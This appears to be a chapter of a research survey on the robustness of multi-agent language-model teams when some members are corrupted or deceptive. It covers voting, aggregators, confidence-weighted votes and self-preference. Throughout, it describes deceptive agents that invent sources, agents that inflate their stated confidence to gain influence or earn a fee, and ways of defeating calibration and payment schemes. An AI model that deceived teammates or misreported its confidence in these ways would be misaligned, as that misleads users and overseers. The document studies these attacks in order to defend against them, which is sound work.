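In the experiments described so far, adversarial or misled agents never outnumber the honest ones. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) considers teams in which most members are corrupted, meaning they have a private instruction favouring the same wrong answer. For example, a travel assistant might consult five agents, three of which have a hidden instruction to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two notice that the hotel has too few rooms for the group, but they lose the vote.

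A rule that counts only final answers, and treats all agents and all answers alike, cannot protect a team from both a corrupted minority and a slight corrupted majority. Suppose five agents split three to two. The votes look the same whichever side is corrupted, so a rule that usually follows the three when the two are corrupted follows the three just as often when the three are corrupted. To protect against both, a team has to use the agents' reasoning as well as their votes.

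In the proposed method, the agents write one answer together, taking turns to add at most 100 tokens (pieces of words) to the same text. If an honest agent writes that the hotel has too few rooms, the next agent has to continue from a text that contains the objection. The team writes five answers this way, with a different agent starting each, and takes a majority vote over them.

The tests used five model families and six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and object tracking. The table gives accuracy averaged over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

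| Corrupted agents out of five | Separate answers, then vote | Shared answers, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 57.4% |

With one or two corrupted agents, a plain vote did as well on average as shared answers, but shared answers did worse in some cases. On one algebra benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder teams with two corrupted agents scored 64.1 per cent with shared answers and 81.2 per cent with a plain vote. With a corrupted majority, shared answers gained 25.1 points on average. Llama 3.3 gained the most, rising from 0.8 to 89.1 per cent on a task about tracking shuffled objects when three agents were corrupted. On the same task, Mistral Small gained only 1.5 points with three corrupted agents and lost 4.6 points with four.

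The same experiments compare voting with an ordinary debate, in which each agent reads the others' complete answers and then writes a new one. Debate was 5.2 points less accurate than voting without discussion when a minority of the agents were corrupted, and 4.0 points more accurate when a majority were. This is evidence for voting without discussion when a designer expects one member of a team of five accurate agents to be corrupted. The experiments don't show how debate would affect accuracy in a team with no corrupted members.

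To find out why shared answers help, the researchers measured how each contribution changed a model's preference for the right answer over the corrupted agents' answer. They used 32 algebra questions and teams with three corrupted agents, and measured preference in log-odds, where zero means the model finds the two answers equally likely. An honest contribution raised the preference by 0.352 on average, while a corrupted one lowered it by only 0.047. A full round with two honest and three corrupted contributions therefore raised it by 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047, or about 0.56. A corrupted agent that continues a sound argument tends to be constrained by the existing text.

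That depends on corrupted agents not resisting correction, and the agents in these tests were mild opponents. In the main experiments, their instruction only expressed confidence in a wrong answer, and some models often ignored it. When all five Llama 4 Scout agents received it, they still scored 80.5 per cent on one logic benchmark. Shared writing still helped when a stronger instruction ordered corrupted agents to choose the wrong answer, but how much it helped depended on the model. The experiments did not include a strategic member that adapts to the discussion, for example by rebutting each correction or planting an early error that later calculations depend on.

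## When one model reads the team's answers and decides

When a single model writes the verdict, an adversarial member only has to persuade that model, whereas in a debate among equals it has to persuade other members before they vote. The deciding model may be a representative agent, which consults its peers and then answers for its user, or an orchestrator, which splits a task among sub-agents and combines their results.

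*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design called a mixture of agents, in which models work in layers. Each model reads the question and all the answers from the previous layer, then writes a new answer. A final model, the aggregator, combines the last layer's answers into one. The design was tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 requests with those of a reference model. Six open models in three layers won 65.1 per cent of the comparisons, against 57.5 per cent for GPT-4o. An aggregator that only picked the best proposed answer did clearly worse than one that wrote its own. Models also improved after reading answers weaker than their own.

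A vote count uses only the choice in each answer, and a member that isn't pivotal can't change the result. An aggregator reads the full answers, so agent 7 could change the verdict however large the majority among the others. A long explanation, a confident tone or an invented source may outweigh five short correct answers. Robust score rules such as the trimmed mean can't help, because there are no scores. The aggregator may also give a different verdict if the same answers arrive in another order, or return an option that nobody proposed.

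### One deceptive agent in a mixture of agents

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, put a deceptive agent into a mixture with two layers of three models and a seventh model as aggregator. The deceiver was Llama 3.1 405B, in the second layer, and the aggregator was Llama 3.1 70B. They told the deceiver to argue against the answers it had read and allowed it to make up evidence. The mixture's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 49.2 per cent to 37.9. The aggregator scores 38.1 alone, so one deceptive agent among six wiped out the gain from using a mixture.

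Weaker deceivers did less damage. Mixtral 8x22B in the same role lowered the team's win rate by 4.5 points, and the 8-billion Llama lowered it by 7.0. Wolf and colleagues conclude that larger deceivers are more dangerous, but the smallest of the three did more harm than the middle one. With a standard error of about 1.5 points on each win rate, the order of those two is uncertain. A bigger aggregator gave little protection against the Mixtral deceiver. The win rate fell by 6.2 points with the 8-billion Llama as aggregator and by 4.5 points with either the 70-billion or the 405-billion version.

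In one published example, the question was what soil suits a cactus. All five honest answers recommended soil that drains well. The deceiver called this a common misconception and cited three journal articles, apparently invented, for the claim that cacti prefer clay and silt. The aggregator then described the question as a matter of debate and suggested mixing in some clay and silt, even though its prompt had warned that some answers might be biased or incorrect. On an arithmetic problem about leftover eggs, the deceiver argued for 5.8 instead of 5, but the aggregator kept the right answer, which it could check by subtracting.

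The second test used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, taken from the QuALITY benchmark. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. The researchers gave the honest agents the right answer and asked them to argue for it without naming it. They gave the deceiver a wrong answer to argue for. A "promoter" did only that, while an "opposer" also argued against the right answer.

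In the worst case, one opposer lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 44.3 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the loss as "48.5%", meaning percentage points, which is 52 per cent of the honest team's accuracy. The introduction gives 53 per cent, probably because another table puts the honest team at 97.2 per cent, which is 52.9 points above 44.3.

That result came from a combination of three conditions: each agent saw only part of the passage, the opposer ignored the first layer's answers, and Mixtral was the aggregator. The table shows accuracy with one opposer in the second layer under other conditions. The honest teams scored between 92.8 and 99.0 per cent.

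| Aggregator | Agents see | Opposer reads earlier answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | Whole passage | Yes | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Whole passage | Yes | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Whole passage | Yes | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Part | Yes | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | Part | No | 68.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Part | Yes | 68.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Part | No | 44.3% |

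Opposers did less harm when they read the honest answers first. Wolf and colleagues explain that truthful material makes it harder for an agent to write a deceptive reply. A promoter did less harm than an opposer, leaving accuracy at 70.2 per cent under the worst conditions.

Part of the loss could come from the missing sixth of the information, since the opposer didn't pass on what was in its part of the passage. To check, the researchers removed the opposer's text and let the aggregator decide from the two honest ones. Accuracy rose to 89.4 per cent, so losing an honest member explains about 3 of the 48.5 points and the misleading text explains the other 45. A majority vote among the three second-layer agents would have been right every time, because the researchers had given two of them the right answer. A real vote would do worse, since honest members can be wrong, but the comparison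 shows that the error came from how the aggregator weighed the three texts.

### Defences that bring back a count

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences, none of which requires knowing who the deceiver is. All of them rely on most of the texts agreeing. In two of them, the aggregator answers once from each possible selection of one, two or three of the three second-layer texts, which gives seven answers. The system then either takes a majority vote over the seven answers, or sorts them into two groups by similarity of meaning, discards the smaller group and has the aggregator write a final answer from the rest. The other two defences sort the second-layer texts themselves into two groups, then either discard the smaller group or show the aggregator which group each text belongs to.

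| Defence | QuALITY, worst case | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37.9% |
| Show the groups to the aggregator | 55% | not tested |
| Vote over seven selections | 61% | not applicable |
| Group the seven answers, drop the smaller group | 80% | 50.1% |
| Group the texts, drop the smaller group | 82% | 50.2% |
| No deceiver | 92% | 49.2% |

The best defences recovered the whole loss on AlpacaEval and about four fifths of it on QuALITY. Dropping the opposer's text by hand gave 89 per cent, so the automatic filter came within about seven points of the result of perfect detection.

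The vote over selections was right 61 per cent of the time, far below the result of a simple calculation. The deceiver's text appears in four of the seven selections, once alone and three times with honest texts. Suppose the aggregator is always right when it reads only honest texts, always wrong when it reads only the deceiver's, and misled by a mixture with probability $p$, independently each time. The vote is then wrong only if all three mixtures mislead the aggregator, so it is right with probability $1-p^3$. The opposer succeeded about half the time, and $p = 0.5$ gives 87.5 per cent. But a text that misleads the aggregator in one mixture will probably mislead it in the next, and honest selections could also fail because each text is based on only part of the passage.

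With three texts, the smaller group is a single text, so the filter discards one answer on every question, even when all the agents are honest. Wolf and colleagues report results only for teams with a deceiver, so they don't show how much the filter hurts an honest team. Their deceivers also didn't try to make their texts resemble the honest ones. A deceiver that knew about the filter could stay close to the others and change one decisive detail, much as a careful manipulator can get an altered ranking past a trimming rule.

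*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) builds the count into the manager's rule and proves bounds for it. The rule returns the answer most similar to a large enough subset of the others, on the assumption that most agents are honest. Copies of one model that share a mistake would also form such a subset.

### A representative agent with five advisers

The aggregator in the QuALITY test had no evidence of its own. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a representative agent that could read the question itself. Five peers each gave an answer and, by default, a one-sentence reason. The representative read these in random order and decided. The number of adversarial peers ranged from zero to five, and all of them were told to argue for the same wrong option.

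The questions came from three benchmarks, covering social stereotypes (BBQ), hard academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) and the choice of software tools (MetaTool). Each BBQ question comes with a text, which contains the answer in half the cases and otherwise leaves it open, so that the right answer is "unknown". The table shows accuracy on the BBQ questions about race and ethnicity, by number of adversaries. The peers ran on the same model as the representative, except when the representative was o4-mini, a reasoning model, whose adversaries ran on GPT-4o.

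| Representative | Answer in the text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 99.0 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 88.2 | 47.4 | 23.7 |
| o4-mini | No | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 66.8 | 54.7 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 99.2 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 79.2 | 59.7 | 51.6 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 99.5 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 88.4 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | Yes | 94.2 | 91.4 | 73.4 | 48.4 | 32.6 | 24.2 |

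One adversary lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than three points in all ten task categories. Other models were less steady. Gemma 3, for example, lost 11 points with one adversary when it had to judge whether a request needed a tool. For most models, accuracy fell sharply once three of the five team members were adversaries. The reasoning model resisted adversaries better than GPT-4o when the text contained the answer, but with three adversaries it did worse when the right answer was "unknown".

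Ko and colleagues compare this pattern to human conformity. Some of it may be obedience to the prompt, which told the representative to choose an answer based on the other agents' responses. Three adversaries backing one option would always win a plain vote among the five peers, so the representative did better than a vote in that case. With one adversary, a strong representative did about as well as a vote would. Unlike the QuALITY aggregator, it had the question's full text to check the arguments against, and it had four honest advisers instead of two.

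The second test varied the adversaries' capability relative to the representative's. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as representative and one adversary, accuracy on BBQ was 88.9 per cent when the adversary ran on the same model and 84.4 per cent when it ran on GPT-4o. With three adversaries, the figures were 75.0 and 67.0 per cent. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as representative, accuracy was 78.9 per cent against three 7-billion adversaries and 69.4 per cent against three 14-billion ones, but the difference was less than one percentage point with a single adversary.

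Capability only partly explained how much harm the adversaries did. On MMLU-Pro and the tool questions, three 14-billion-parameter Qwen adversaries did more harm to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen than three GPT-4o adversaries did. Ko and colleagues suggest that models are more easily persuaded by others of the same family, but they did not test this directly. They describe the whole effect as "perceived expertise", although the representative was never told which model had written an answer. In one published case, it sided with a single 14-billion-parameter adversary against four honest peers, and its explanation did not mention the adversary's skill.

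Length mattered most for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen on BBQ questions whose text contained the answer. On the questions about race and ethnicity, accuracy fell from 91.4 to 81.2 per cent when a single adversary extended its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs, or from about 58 words to 253. Adding a second adversary with a one-sentence reason instead lowered accuracy to 73.4 per cent, so the longer text reduced it a little over half as much as the extra adversary did. On the other tasks, and for the 7-billion-parameter model, lengthening the argument lowered accuracy by between zero and about four points. Three paragraphs can also contain more arguments than one sentence, and the experiment did not pad a short argument with empty text to separate the effect of length from that of content.

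Style had the least consistent effect. Three adversaries stressed their credibility, their logic or their readers' emotions. None of these styles lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy more than three plainly worded adversaries did, and on some BBQ questions accuracy rose slightly. All three styles lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's accuracy by up to seven points on BBQ questions with no answer in the text, but had no effect on those with one. On MMLU-Pro, credibility and logic worked best. These results are weak evidence of what style would do for a lone strategic member, because the adversaries already held a majority.

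### Orchestrators that accept a single result

An orchestrator often asks only one sub-agent for each part of a task, so it has no second answer to compare. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a benchmark in which people have marked the agents' errors. In 78 of the runs (53.1 per cent), they found an orchestrator that accepted one result as final without checking it. This happened 110 times, and 107 of these errors were rated high-impact.

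Nobody attacked any of these runs. They show points where a false report from one sub-agent would probably have passed straight into the final answer, but not how often an attacker would succeed there, or that any agent tried to mislead another. The count may also miss cases, because people marked errors and may not have marked an unchecked result that happened to be right.

The 53.1 per cent figure includes failures other than misplaced trust in a sub-agent. Some of the runs come from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, where one agent directs another. The rest come from SWE-Bench Lite, a set of programming tasks that a single agent handled. Percentages that Bappy and colleagues give for a different failure imply 116 GAIA runs and 31 SWE-Bench Lite runs. Depending on how many of the 78 affected runs had a single agent, between 41 and 67 per cent of the runs with a sub-agent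 were affected. In the paper's own example, the orchestrator planned four searches but answered at the second step from what it claimed to know of the literature. It skipped its checks without relying on a sub-agent's report.

Bappy and colleagues also attacked their own ten-agent system, running it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. They report that false plans and forged reviews got past the orchestrator in 79 to 83 per cent of attempts. However, they call another attack the most effective, although its success rate of 61 to 72 per cent is the lowest of the four. They conclude that a system's structure matters far more than the model it runs on. They give the largest difference between models as 7 points, but the range for that attack is 11 points. The QuALITY results also count against their conclusion. With the whole passage available and one opposer in the same seat, replacing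 the smallest Llama aggregator with the largest raised accuracy from 71.8 to 91.8 per cent.

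## Experiments with votes weighted by reported confidence

A model that reads every answer before deciding can judge the content of the answers, but one misleading answer may sway it. A weighted vote still counts votes, but gives more weight to members that are more likely to be right. This requires an estimate of each member's reliability, which many systems get by asking the members how confident they are.

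### The best weights for known accuracies

Suppose agents vote independently on a question with two equally likely options, A and B, and agent $i$ is right with a known probability $c_i$. A vote for A from that agent is $c_i/(1-c_i)$ times as likely if A is right as it is if B is right. Independent evidence multiplies, so the odds in favour of A are the product of these ratios for the agents that chose A, divided by the product for those that chose B. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

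$$\ln\frac{P(\mathrm{A})}{P(\mathrm{B})}=\sum_{i \text{ for A}}\ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}-\sum_{i \text{ for B}}\ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}.$$

A team choosing between two options is right most often if it gives each vote a weight of $\ln(c/(1-c))$, the log-odds of the voter's accuracy $c$, and picks the option with the larger total. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. An agent with accuracy 0.7 gets a weight of 0.85, one with 0.99 gets 4.60, and one that guesses at random gets zero.

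In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) extend the rule to $K$ options, where the best weight for an agent with accuracy $c$ is $\ln((K-1)c/(1-c))$. With four options, an agent with an accuracy of 0.7 gets a weight of 1.95, because a mistaken agent could have picked any of three wrong answers. Both versions assume that the agents err independently. If two copies of a model always give the same answer, they should count once, but the formula counts them twice.

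### What one inflated claim can do

The rule becomes dangerous when agents report $c$ themselves. In the team of seven, suppose six honest agents each have accuracy 0.7 and report it, while the seventh always votes for the wrong one of two options and claims 0.99. The seventh agent's weight of 4.60 exceeds the combined 4.24 of five honest agents, so the team is right only if all six honest agents are right, which happens 11.8 per cent of the time. If the seventh agent claimed 0.994, it would outvote all six.

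If each vote instead counts in direct proportion to its stated confidence, the strategic member has a weight of 0.99, and two honest agents with a combined weight of 1.40 are enough to outvote it.

| Weights | Strategic member | Each honest member | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 0.744 |
| Stated confidence, claim of 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.744 |
| Log-odds, claim of 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 0.420 |
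| Log-odds, claim of 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.85 | 0.118 |
| Log-odds, claim of 0.994 | 5.11 | 0.85 | 0 |

Having more answer options helps a little. With four options, a reported confidence of 0.99 has a weight of 5.69, slightly less than the combined 5.84 of three honest agents that agree. But log-odds have no upper limit, and a reported confidence of 0.999 has a weight of 8.01, more than four honest agents combined.

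### Does stated confidence help an honest team?

There is little evidence that reported confidence improves honest teams. RECONCILE, a 2023 system by Chen and colleagues, had three models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) discuss a question for up to three rounds, stating their confidence each time, and held the weighted vote using the correction function $f$. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the system scored 79.0 per cent with confidence and 77.7 per cent without it. On the sample of 100 questions, that gain is about one question, which is less than the variation between runs.

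The version without confidence also hid the confidence scores from the agents during the discussion, so the weights may not have caused even that gain. Chen and colleagues say an unweighted majority vote works well too. They also report that the agents agreed on every question by the third round, at which point no set of positive weights can change the answer.

The correction $f$ depends only on the confidence an agent reports, so a strategic member can report whichever value gets the largest weight. The maximum of $f$ limits how much weight a member can gain by lying, but $f$ gives a liar the same weight as a member who reports the same confidence with good reason.

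Later measurements suggest that stated confidence carries little information about individual questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10, then compared each rating with the probability the model internally assigned to its chosen option. Across questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. Smaller models without instruction tuning often gave a rating of 8 or 10 whatever the question, and weighting votes by confidence has no effect when every member reports the same number.

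Models trained to follow instructions, which developers normally use as agents, had a larger typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy (0.287) than models without that training (0.191). Internal probabilities are imperfect too, so their low correlation with the ratings doesn't prove that the ratings are useless for predicting right answers.

Checking reported confidence against known answers seems to make it more useful. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) examined two-agent debates with 30 pairs of models on five benchmarks. It reports good results for a weighted vote when the researchers first calibrated and weighted the confidences on validation data. Weighted voting on two zero-shot answers alone did not do well.

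Even good estimates of accuracy add little when members are about equally strong. Ai and colleagues compared a plain majority vote of four models with a log-odds vote that gave each model one fixed weight. The log-odds vote raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent on MMLU and from 72.2 to 73.7 on UltraFeedback, where the models predict which of two answers the dataset marks as better. The best single model still did better on MMLU, at 91.0 per cent. A weight that varied with each question might add more. Weighting therefore gains a point or two when all members are honest, while in the calculation for seven agents one liar lowers the accuracy of a log-odds vote by more than 60 points.

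Positive weights also cannot correct an error that every member shares. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) found that their teams of three models were wrong on 18 per cent of the questions on which all three agreed.

### Overconfidence and strategic inflation

An honest member may overstate its confidence because it misjudges itself, but this error is fairly regular, so a designer can measure it and correct for it. A strategic member, which overstates its confidence to gain influence, can change its reports in response to the correction.

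Overconfidence among honest agents can reduce a liar's advantage. If agents with accuracy 0.7 all claim 0.9, each has a log-odds weight of 2.20, and a liar who claims 0.99 outvotes two of them, instead of the five it would outvote if they claimed 0.7. The liar can respond by claiming higher confidence.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured overconfidence in debates where the two sides could not both be right. Ten models argued 60 policy debates in pairs, and after each of three speeches every debater privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speech to 83.3 per cent after the closing speech. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides' final estimates were above 75 per cent.

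Models that debated copies of themselves, and knew the opponent was equally capable, still raised their reported confidence of winning from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, they began at 50.0 and finished at 57.1. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise to about three points.

These estimates were private and earned the debaters no extra influence, so most of the inflation looks like misjudgment. In another set of self-debates, both sides could see each other's estimates, and the average opening estimate was 63.5 per cent, practically the same as in private. That doesn't rule out strategic inflation in a weighted vote, where reporting a higher number directly increases a member's influence. The estimates also measured confidence in winning a policy debate, which has no right answer,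 rather than confidence in a fact.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which a model reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user decides whether to delegate the task to it or do it herself. The model earns a fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails, but a failure may damage its reputation in the next round. The researchers told the model its true probability of success, so misjudgment could not explain an inaccurate report.

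The agent claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56 per cent of the tasks it knew it would probably fail. It lied less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

A second test used real mathematics questions, on which the agent had to estimate its own accuracy. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 0.822 but was right 72.6 per cent of the time, so it was overconfident by about 0.10. In the game, the gap rose to 0.19. The initial 0.10 was misjudgment, and the incentive added the rest.

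The reports also became less informative. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right 86.8 per cent of the time outside the game and 74.0 per cent within it. Treating a reported 0.9 from the game as accurate would give that vote a weight of 2.20, when the observed accuracy justifies 1.05. However, the game has one agent and no vote, and its agent wants a fee, whereas a strategic voter wants its answer adopted.

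### One agent that always claims certainty

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* provides the most direct test of inflated confidence in a team. It compares two ways for agents to revise their answers over six rounds. In CP-WBFT, an earlier method, agents favour answers whose senders report high confidence. In Self-Anchored Consensus, agents ignore the reported confidence and score the answers themselves.

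The main experiment on common-sense questions had seven agents, which all read each other's responses. Four honest agents ran on GPT-5 and two on the weaker GPT-4o. The seventh agent was adversarial. In every round, it sent an old answer that GPT-4o had written to an unrelated question and reported a confidence of 1.0.

Self-Anchored Consensus begins with each agent answering the question and scoring its own answer from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt tells the agent to solve the problem independently first, then to rate the proposed answer. After that, every round has four steps:

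1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores every answer it receives, with the same prompt that it used for its own.
3. It looks at the neighbours that scored strictly below its own answer and discards up to $F$ of them, starting with the lowest. $F$ is the number of bad neighbours the designer wants to tolerate.
4. It writes a new answer after reading its old one and the remaining answers, listed from highest score to lowest. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is right. It then scores the result.

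Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its six neighbours 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four neighbours score below 0.8. With $F=3$, the value used in the experiments, the agent discards the lowest three, leaving 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The rule resembles the filter that ignores extreme neighbours in a discussion, and it also needs a communication graph robust enough that discarding messages does not split the team.

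The table gives results for complete graphs. "Agents" is the average accuracy of all seven members before and after the six rounds, and "team" is how often the final majority was right.

| Questions and honest models | CP-WBFT, agents | CP-WBFT, team | Self-Anchored, agents | Self-Anchored, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 common-sense (GPT-5, GPT-4o) | 69.0 → 14.3% | 16.7% | 69.5 → 69.5% | 83.3% |
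| 100 mathematics (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5) | 52.7 → 42.3% | 43.0% | 53.7 → 54.1% | 80.0% |
| 500 mathematics (small Qwen models) | 56.6 → 45.5% | 47.2% | 55.7 → 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Competition mathematics (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 57.1 → 5.7% | 10.0% | 57.1 → 53.3% | 93.3% |

The agents' average accuracy includes the adversary, which is always wrong, so with one adversary among seven agents it can't exceed 6/7, or 85.7 per cent. This makes the 69.5 per cent look worse than it is. The final majority was right on 25 of the 30 common-sense questions under Self-Anchored Consensus, compared with five under CP-WBFT.

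The gap between 25 and five right answers out of 30 is too large for chance to explain, since the 95 per cent intervals are about 65 to 94 per cent and 6 to 35 per cent. Smaller differences mean little with so few questions. The match at 69.5 per cent before and after is partly luck, because the strong agents' accuracy varied between 67 and 83 per cent from round to round. After the fifth round, the average for all seven agents was only about 62 per cent.

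With Self-Anchored Consensus, the team did about as well as one strong member. On the common-sense questions, a GPT-5 agent working alone was right about 83 per cent of the time, the same as the final majority. On the 500 mathematics questions, though, the method raised small models above their starting level.

The comparison lacks an unweighted vote on the agents' first answers, which would have scored highest in the last row. That test had four honest agents and three adversaries, and the honest agents all began with the right answer to every question, so an unweighted vote would have been right every time. Accuracy was 93.3 per cent after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus and 10 per cent with CP-WBFT.

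The protection also requires more model calls. Self-Anchored Consensus needs $n(1+2T)$ calls for $n$ agents and $T$ rounds. With seven agents and six rounds, that is 91 calls, compared with seven for a plain vote.

The adversary's attack was also crude. It answered an unrelated question, which a receiver can easily recognise as wrong, and this did so much damage under CP-WBFT only because the method relied on the confidence reported with each answer. A plausible wrong answer might score higher than the receiver's own, and the filter never discards an answer that does. The researchers acknowledge that an honest agent that is sure of a wrong answer may also reject its neighbours' correct ones. They tested only this kind of attack, in teams of seven and nine agents.

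### Limiting the weight a claim can earn

A designer who wants to keep using reported confidence can cap it to limit a liar's weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) models a discussion in which each answer counts in proportion to a confidence above 0 and no higher than 1, so no message can count for more than one full vote. But a liar can still outweigh honest members who report low confidence. If they report 0.2 each, one liar who reports 1 counts as much as five of them. The designer therefore also needs a lower limit, so that a liar can never count for more honest votes than the upper limit divided by the lower one.

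In the team of seven, a strategic member gains nothing over an equal vote as long as its vote weighs less than two honest members' votes combined. With log-odds weights, a designer can ensure this by capping reported confidence at 0.8. The highest weight is then 1.39, or 1.6 times that of an honest member reporting 0.7.

The cap reduces accuracy if one honest member is much better than the rest. Suppose one agent has accuracy 0.95 and six have 0.6. With uncapped log-odds weights, the group always follows the expert and is right 95 per cent of the time. With the cap at 0.8, the other agents can overrule the expert if at least five of them vote against it, and accuracy falls to 92.3 per cent. A plain majority is right 80.7 per cent of the time, so for this team the cap preserves most of the benefit of knowing who the expert is. This assumes that honest members do not report confidence much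 below their accuracy.

### Weights from a track record

The system can instead weight each member's vote based on its past answers. Stan and Napoletano have three models propose, challenge and concede answers over three rounds. Their method counts only which answers each model supported or opposed, ignoring the wording and stated confidence, so no model can gain by claiming certainty. It estimates each model's reliability from questions with known answers, and about 25 of these were enough. With honest teams, the weighted vote was right 1.7 percentage points more often than a plain vote.

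On two-option questions, a member whose reliability is below one half gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer. In the attacks, the corrupted members had an estimated reliability of 0.18 to 0.24, compared with 0.55 to 0.66 for the honest members.

A reliability of 0.2 corresponds to a weight of −1.39. If the always-wrong member of the team of seven has that weight, the team is right whenever at least three of the six honest agents are. Its accuracy rises to 0.930, compared with 0.874 for an entirely honest team, because when a member is always wrong on a yes-or-no question, the opposite of its vote is always right.

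However, a strategic member can exploit negative weights by deliberately failing the calibration questions and then voting for the right answer, which pushes the team towards the wrong one. Setting every negative weight to zero would prevent this, but the team would lose the extra accuracy that negative weights provide.

According to Stan and Napoletano, the method works only if the member misbehaves during calibration, behaves the same way afterwards, and keeps the same seat in the team. A member that is honest until the weights are fixed stays trusted until someone updates them, as with the attacker that answered warm-up questions correctly in the experiments on stubborn neighbours. Ebrahimi and colleagues update their credibility scores after each question, which shortens that period. In one design, these scores raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 teams with three adversaries from 23 to 42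 per cent on school mathematics problems.

Because known answers may be unavailable, Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often agents agree. Suppose six independent agents answer two-option questions with accuracy 0.7 and a seventh is always wrong. Any two of the six agree 58 per cent of the time, but each agrees with the seventh only 30 per cent of the time. The pattern would be identical if the six had accuracy 0.3 and the seventh were always right. To choose between these two cases, the method assumes that every agent does at least as well as guessing. An adversarial member breaks that assumption, and several that vote together would make each other look reliable. Ai and colleagues did not test an adversary.

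### Paying for honest confidence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile even if nobody knows the right answer. In peer prediction, the system pays a member according to how well its report predicts another member's answer. Suppose every agent has accuracy 0.7 and one is 70 per cent sure of A. It should expect a peer to answer A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The system turns a stated confidence $c$ into the forecast $q = 0.7c + 0.3(1-c)$ and pays

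$$1-(x-q)^2,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the peer answers A and 0 if it answers B. On average the agent earns most when $q$ equals its true expectation. An honest report of 0.7 earns 0.756, and a claim of 0.99 earns 0.743.

The scheme assumes that the peer answers honestly, that the agents' errors are independent and that the system has access to the peer's accuracy. If two members agree in advance to answer A with full confidence every time, each earns 0.91, more than it would by answering honestly.

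The payment must also matter more to the member than the team's answer does. In the example, the false claim costs the member 0.0135 per question. If the member values having its answer adopted at one unit, and the claim raises the chance of that by 50 percentage points, the system would have to multiply its payments by about 37 to make honesty the better choice. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which guarantees of truthful forecasts fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. An adversarial member acting for an outsider may not value the payment at all.

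The agent in the delegation game changed its reports because of a fee that existed only in its instructions. Promised payments might also lead a self-interested agent to report more honestly, but that experiment did not test this because it rewarded only delegation.

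## Measurements of self-preference when agents judge their own answers

An agent that reports its confidence judges only its own answer, but in some teams the members write answers and then vote on, rank or score all of them. In Karpathy's LLM Council, for instance, the four models that assess the answers also wrote them. The obvious answer for a strategic member to promote is its own, and an honest member may also favour its own without meaning to.

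### How one self-vote decides a result

Five agents each write a plan for repairing the crashed program and then vote for the best plan. Agents 2, 3 and 4 think plan 1 is best, while agents 1 and 5 think plan 2 is. Agents 1 and 2 therefore each prefer the other's plan to their own.

| Who votes for their own plan | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plans 3, 4 and 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 2 | 0 each | Plan 1 |
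| Agent 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 each | Plan 2 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 each | Plan 1 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 each | Decided by tie-break |

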